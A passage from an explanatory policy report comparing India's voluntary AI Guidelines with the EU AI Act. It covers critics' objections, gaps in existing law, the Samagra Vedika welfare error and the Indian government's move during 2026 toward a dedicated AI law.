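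Until then, applicants in the EU depend on data protection law and older laws against discrimination, much as applicants in India depend on existing statutes. Unlike those statutes, EU data protection law can already require an employer to assess the risks of such a program before using it.

### Acting before or after harm

India's argument for waiting starts from the state's limited capacity. According to MeitY's committee, officials and regulators often lack the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases or manage their risks. If they had to approve systems in advance, they might delay useful products without catching the dangerous ones. The EU's experience gives this argument some support, because the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union justified their delay partly on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. India would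 probably find it even harder to prepare.

The committee also wants to avoid burdensome rules while the industry is at a "nascent stage". Compliance work that a large company can afford might use up much of a start-up's budget. The committee argues that rules should reflect harms found in India. A fairness test designed in Europe or the United States may not measure caste bias, so it wants test datasets that represent Indian society.

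Waiting for evidence is a problem because some harms leave very little of it. Each applicant in Pune sees only their own rejection, and the pattern becomes visible only when someone compares thousands of decisions, which no one is required to do.

India argues that existing laws and sector regulators can deal with such harms in the meantime. This argument is less convincing for recruitment than for banking, because the Guidelines' illustrative list of responsible institutions omits the labour ministry.

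Limited regulatory capacity can also be a reason to impose duties on developers before their programs are used. When developers have to test their programs and keep records, they pay for most of the work. Without those records, investigators have to reconstruct what a program did, which takes more time and expertise. India could require testing and record-keeping for a few sensitive uses without asking officials to approve every product.

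The EU's case rests on prevention and legal certainty. A court can order compensation years after a biased rejection, but it can't restore the career the applicant might have had. Under common rules, developers also know their obligations before they invest in a product, and they don't have to comply with 27 different national regimes.

But prevention works only for dangers that legislators foresee. The original act had no specific ban on "nudification" apps, and the EU added one after the apps had spread. India also made its deepfake rules in response to visible harm.

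The delay is the main objection to the claim of certainty. Companies that prepared for August 2026 spent money on rules that were then delayed by 16 months, while competitors that had waited gained time. The European Commission replies that the new timetable is clear and that the changes make compliance easier while keeping the act's protections. Fixed dates address the complaint about shifting deadlines, but companies also need to know how to comply. They are supposed to learn that from the standards, for which the Omnibus sets no firm deadline. It calls only for the Commission to have supporting measures ready "in due time".

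## How were the Guidelines received, and why is the government now considering a law?

India had debated AI regulation well before the Guidelines. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a paper for the think tank Carnegie India, examined views in government, industry and civil society on whether the country needed new rules. When the Guidelines came out, supporters welcomed a flexible start, while digital rights groups and some lawyers objected that the document was not binding. Within eight months, MeitY officials were talking about a law, though they gave different reasons from the critics.

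### The case for a light touch

A week after the release, Matthan (2025), a member of the drafting committee, defended its work in *India's guidelines on AI governance will aid innovation*, published in the business newspaper Mint. He was pleased that the recommendations would become the basis for governing AI in India, but stressed that they were only recommendations and that the government would decide which steps to take. Critics who found powers missing from the document therefore had a complaint against the government as well as the committee.

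Mint's *Pragmatism marks our move to keep AI in line* (2025) called the Guidelines "a pragmatic step forward" and contrasted them with the "rigid" regulation of the West. Its support was conditional, because it expected the results to show whether India needed a dedicated AI bill. Ashish Tulsankar, a Mumbai entrepreneur quoted in The Federal's *India's AI governance guidelines*, placed India "in the middle" between the EU's strict rules and the American preference for guidelines and standards.

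Officials made three arguments of their own. Jitin Prasada, the minister of state, told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha, in December 2025 that the Guidelines were agile and flexible, and that sector regulators would handle enforcement within their own mandates. IT Secretary S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, told an industry meeting on 16 December that India already had many laws and that he preferred not to add one "unless you absolutely have to", as Rediff's *AI Regulation* reported. The Press Information Bureau reported in February 2026 that nearly 90% of Indian start-ups used AI in some form, so a general duty to test or register AI systems could have applied to most of them.

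The Reserve Bank has since provided good evidence for relying on regulators' expertise. According to the July edition of *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (Nadkarni, 2026), it gave banks until 30 June to submit board-approved assessments of their vulnerability to cyber risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of models, including AI systems that banks buy from other companies. It did not need an AI act for either step. But few Indian regulators know their industry as well or have as much power over it.

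### Voluntary measures and who enforces them

The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), a digital rights organisation, wrote one of the most detailed criticisms, *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, published in The Wire in November 2025. The IFF reads the third sutra as a presumption in favour of deployment whenever regulators are uncertain or interests compete. It fears that people who depend on the state for essential services will become test subjects for risky systems.

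The IFF's main objection is that companies would regulate themselves before the government considers binding rules. Companies first adopt voluntary commitments, then publish their safety test results, and then face scrutiny from the public, their peers and perhaps parliament. On the IFF's reading, MeitY would consider making some of these measures mandatory only if they proved inadequate over 9 to 12 months. The IFF calls this "trust but verify later" and argues that self-regulation in fast-moving, profitable industries often delays accountability. Its submission had asked for binding duties on high-risk uses, grounded in the constitution's guarantees of equality, free expression and personal liberty. The final Guidelines treat unfairness mainly as a failure of responsible innovation, so someone harmed by a biased system gains no new legal claim.

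The IFF did find improvements on the January draft, including more concrete plans for institutions and better language on certifying AI-generated content. Amber Sinha, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, was harsher in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing* (2025). Sinha thought the Guidelines offered little on enforcement beyond urging regulators to be vigilant, and that they recommended graded liability while warning against accountability that might stifle innovation. In Sinha's view, the Guidelines specifically addressed only deepfakes, a politically sensitive subject, and mainly gave India a framework to present at its February AI summit.

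Prasada came closest to giving an official reply in an answer to parliament on 19 December. He said the Guidelines "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems" because they take a risk-based approach and sector regulators remain responsible for oversight. Since the Guidelines are not binding, that assurance is much stronger for a bank's lending model than for a tutoring app that no regulator clearly supervises.

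The answer also described government-funded projects on deepfake detection, privacy protection and cybersecurity at the Indian Institutes of Technology and elsewhere (Press Information Bureau). Such tools can help a regulator discover a violation, but only where a rule forbids the conduct.

### Gaps in existing law

SCC Online's *human-centric AI legislative framework in India*, a legal paper, criticises the Guidelines for barely explaining why India should keep to its current laws when AI differs so much from older technology. It argues that the IT Act and the DPDP Act mostly assume traditional software, whose behaviour follows from its code. A trained model's behaviour also depends on its data, so an investigator may not find the cause of a bad decision by reading the program. The criticism is slightly overstated, because the drafting committee matched harms with statutes in its annexes,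 though this doesn't show that a victim could win a case under those statutes.

MeitY's reply, given to a parliamentary committee, is that the IT Act is technology-neutral and applies to every computer resource, whether or not it uses AI (Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, 2026). Neutral wording brings AI within the act but does not settle who is liable for it. When the MP Manish Tewari asked in the summer of 2026 whether chatbots count as intermediaries and so enjoy immunity, Prasada replied that it depends on the service, the system's functions and the provisions that apply (Nadkarni, *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, August 2026). The drafting committee had raised the same doubt the previous November.

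Courts have filled some of the gaps. On 24 July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused interim relief to the news agency ANI in its copyright case against OpenAI. The court provisionally found that copyright law's fair-dealing exception covered OpenAI's storage of ANI's works for training. The ruling gives developers some reassurance, but the case continues.

On deepfakes, existing law worked for two politicians. The Delhi High Court ordered the removal of five posts about the MP Raghav Chadha on 1 July, and the Bombay High Court ordered platforms to take down fabricated material about the minister Nitin Gadkari on 5 August. Private citizens can use the courts too. On 2 July, the Madras High Court directed the police to investigate promptly after a woman's morphed images were circulated without her consent, but she had to go to court to get that order. The Bombay judges questioned why platforms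 had no way to deal with clearly abusive material without making victims sue.

The parliamentary committee presented its report on 30 March 2026. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee asked the government to explore the possibility of a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI and to consider age limits on some platforms. Telecomlive's *Parliamentary panel calls for comprehensive AI law* contrasts the recommendation on a law with the government's view that existing laws were sufficient, but its headline makes the recommendation sound firmer than it was. Parts of the report were already out of date. The committee urged MeitY to hurry with draft rules on synthetic content, although the final rules had taken effect in February.

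### Rules made by one ministry

Pattanaik objects on constitutional grounds that nearly all of India's binding AI rules come from a single ministry, MeitY, acting under the IT Act, and that Parliament has never voted on them. MeitY can therefore issue and withdraw them easily, as it did with the permission requirement of March 2024, which leaves companies unable to plan around the rules and citizens unable to rely on them.

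Civil society groups made a related complaint about further changes to the IT Rules that MeitY proposed on 30 March 2026. The ministry called the changes "clarificatory and procedural", but Global Network Initiative said in its *GNI Statement on India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) that they were substantive and could expand censorship and weaken privacy and due process. The Software Freedom Law Centre, India (SFLC.in) warned of "unprecedented amounts of digital censorship", and the Editors Guild of India was among the press bodies that demanded the changes be withdrawn, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. In February, the IFF and the Center for the Study of Organized Hate had criticised the three-hour limit for removing unlawful synthetic content, in a report described in Newslaundry's *Ahead of AI summit, report raises concerns about India’s AI governance*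 (2026).

These complaints concern the IT Rules, not the Guidelines. They are that the government binds companies too tightly on speech, whereas critics of the voluntary measures want stricter rules on safety. Both problems can arise from the lack of an AI act, because MeitY then has to use its existing powers, and the IT Act gives it power mainly over online content.

A dispute over WhatsApp shows how broadly the government can use that power. In the summer of 2026, MeitY feared that WhatsApp's planned usernames would help fraudsters. It gave the company three days to explain why the ministry should not act against the feature under the IT Act, and asked it to hold back the feature in India during the consultation. Nadkarni notes that this led people to ask whether the government was using platforms' immunity to approve products before launch. The feature has nothing to do with AI, but the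 Guidelines advise regulators to avoid mandatory approvals of this kind.

Krishnan defends ministry rules on practical grounds, saying in July that new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the government's initial concerns. A dedicated law would not necessarily end rule-making by the ministry. The DPDP Act could not apply until the government had written the rules for it, and an AI act could likewise leave the important details to MeitY.

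### Samagra Vedika and the state's own systems

The Guidelines encourage public agencies, like other deployers, to explain their systems and handle complaints, but they create no special obligations for the state. In The Wire, the IFF lists what is missing: a public register of the algorithms used in welfare and policing, a right to a human alternative for essential services, and an ombudsman or tribunal for people harmed by automated decisions. The drafting committee approvingly cites New Zealand's Algorithm Charter, a set of commitments by government agencies, but proposes no binding Indian equivalent. Freedom-of-information requests are a weak substitute. The IFF points out that the DPDP Act narrowed the right to information, and that Digi Yatra, a system for airport passengers, is run by a private body the right does not cover.

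Pattanaik bases his case for an AI act on Samagra Vedika, the Telangana platform that wrongly linked a Hyderabad widow's family to a car. Officials accepted the match, so the family lost their subsidised rice, and nobody explained the match to them. A previous state government built the platform, but Pattanaik does not blame one party. He objects that no rules bind any government that uses such a system.

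If Telangana's officials had followed every sutra, People First would have left the final decision to a person. The qualifier "as far as possible" would not have excused them, because cancelling a family's rations can wait for a person's decision. But people were already involved in this case, and they accepted the computer's output. Human control would have saved the family's rice only if an official had to compare the records before stopping it, which the sutra doesn't specify. A fairness test might also have missed the fault, because confusing two men with similar names does not necessarily disadvantage a particular caste or religion.

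Understandable by Design would have helped more. If the family had received a notice that mentioned the car, they could have answered that the husband pulled a rickshaw. A complaints channel would have let them submit that answer, although the Guidelines don't require benefits to continue while officials consider a complaint. The proposed incident database might also have revealed the pattern once many families had reported the same kind of error.

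All of this assumes that the state government is willing to follow the Guidelines. Telangana could have ignored the sutras without breaking any law, and MeitY would have had no power under the Guidelines to intervene. The Guidelines describe some useful safeguards, but they would not have entitled the widow to any of them.

The same risk exists in Assam, where an app uses AI to monitor school attendance. The parliamentary committee's report praises the app, which has removed 400,000 "ghost students" from the rolls and saved money on meals, uniforms and textbooks. The passage gives no figure for real children removed by mistake. Ministries sent in about 762 suggestions for using AI after the February summit, according to Nadkarni, so the number of such systems is likely to grow.

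Pattanaik wants a law that holds the state to the same standard as business. He would build it on India's public digital infrastructure, borrow the EU AI Act's risk-based design and learn from Europe's mistakes. He considers the content of the law more important than whether it passes. The law's definition of AI would be crucial, because a program can match names across databases without machine learning, and a narrow definition might exclude the system that motivates his argument.

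### From "not required" to "the time is getting right"

Prasada, speaking for the government, told the Rajya Sabha on 19 December 2025 that India did not need a new horizontal AI law (one covering all sectors) "at this stage". In April 2026, according to Khaitan & Co's *Global AI Brief* (2026), the government asked its new coordinating group, the AIGEG, to evaluate whether the law needed amendment, a mandate that allowed for new legislation without promising it.

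The government's position changed publicly on 11 June 2026, when Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, told the Press Trust of India that the country needed a fresh law for AI. On 3 July, Krishnan said, "Probably the time has come to look at a separate legislation," as quoted in The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). He gave no timetable, because officials can prepare a draft but do not control when a law comes out. On 9 July he said the ministry would start consulting stakeholders and drafting the law.

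At the launch of a World Bank report on AI on 8 October, Vaishnaw said the ministry would publish a consultation paper within a month, with safety as its most important subject. The paper would also cover workers' skills and ways to ensure that AI left nobody behind, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (Aryan, 2026) quotes him as saying the paper would "form the basis for the regulations on AI". The word "regulations" could still have meant more ministry rules under the IT Act.

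On 23 October Vaishnaw went further and said that AI's risks now warranted a law as well as additional regulation. According to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026), he named banking, manufacturing, services, finance and insurance as sectors adopting AI quickly but proposed no duties for them. The timetable for public consultation had also changed from the promised month to "the coming weeks", which the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) also reported.

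The consultation paper missed its original deadline in early November. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) linked the delay to global concerns over AI and encryption. The ministry's explanation is plausible, but it could also justify further delays because the models will keep developing. At the start of December, the minister wanted a law, but the government had not published a proposal for one.

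### The reasons for the change

In June, Vaishnaw's stated reason for considering a law was that the IT Act dates from 2000, when "the world of AI" was very different. That was equally true in December, when his ministry saw no need for a new law. On 3 July, Krishnan said existing rules had coped with early problems such as deepfakes. He added that new threats were emerging as the technology evolved, so the government might need to "think more deeply", according to Kumar (2026), in *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*.

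Later that month, Krishnan added an international reason in an interview reported by IANS. He said the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation and was now restricting access to certain frontier models, which he took as a sign that opinion had changed worldwide. In October, Vaishnaw spoke of deepfakes and the growing threat of cyberattacks.

Commentators have offered broader explanations. Tiwari (2026), in *India's AI Reckoning*, argues that the American restrictions and alarming UN findings on safety standards destroyed the government's confidence in industry self-regulation. Krishnan's remark supports the part about the American restrictions, but he did not say that India had lost faith in industry. In October, Vaishnaw still expected companies to take the main responsibility for AI's risks. Nadkarni suggested in July that the new provisions might be part of a long-planned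 overhaul of the IT Act. In August, Nadkarni saw a possible law as a way to bring order to the growing number of principles, sector rules and court decisions.

The timing suggests that concern about frontier models is also a reason the government is considering a law. On 5 June, six days before Vaishnaw's interview, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank said that the government and the financial regulators were occupied with models in the class of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. No official has publicly connected the two, so the link is an inference.

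In these statements, the officials do not accept the critics' main arguments. Krishnan maintains that existing laws worked for the early problems, whereas according to the IFF and SCC Online's paper, they were inadequate from the start. The officials also have different targets from the critics. In July Krishnan spoke of "safeguards and guardrails that AI platforms must follow". Aryan reports that Vaishnaw plans to select approved companies that can bid for government departments' AI projects. This might keep out careless suppliers, but it would not oblige an official to check a system's decision.

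### Reversal or planned review?

EconoTimes describes Vaishnaw's October remarks as a change in the government's stated position, and to Nadkarni, the June interview seemed to contradict the earlier stance. Krishnan argued in July that the government had been consistent. He said he and the minister had always said they would consider regulation "when the time is right", and the time was now "getting right".

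The wording of the Guidelines supports him, because they rejected a separate law only for the time being. In March 2026, only three months after Prasada said that no horizontal AI law was needed, the parliamentary committee noted that officials were still working on a Digital India Act that would address AI.

But the review did not happen as the drafting committee had planned. The committee had wanted to base binding rules on incident data and an assessment of the voluntary measures. Vaishnaw and Krishnan instead cited an old statute, new threats and events abroad when they explained their change of mind. Those may be good reasons to legislate, but they don't answer Mint's question of how well the Guidelines worked.

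A statute may also keep much of the light-touch approach. Krishnan wants rules that do not stifle innovation, and Vaishnaw insists that law can govern AI only alongside technical solutions. A short act defining the liability of developers and deployers would fit the Guidelines, since the committee asked for that clarification. A duty to test high-risk systems before use would be a much larger departure, and neither official has proposed one.
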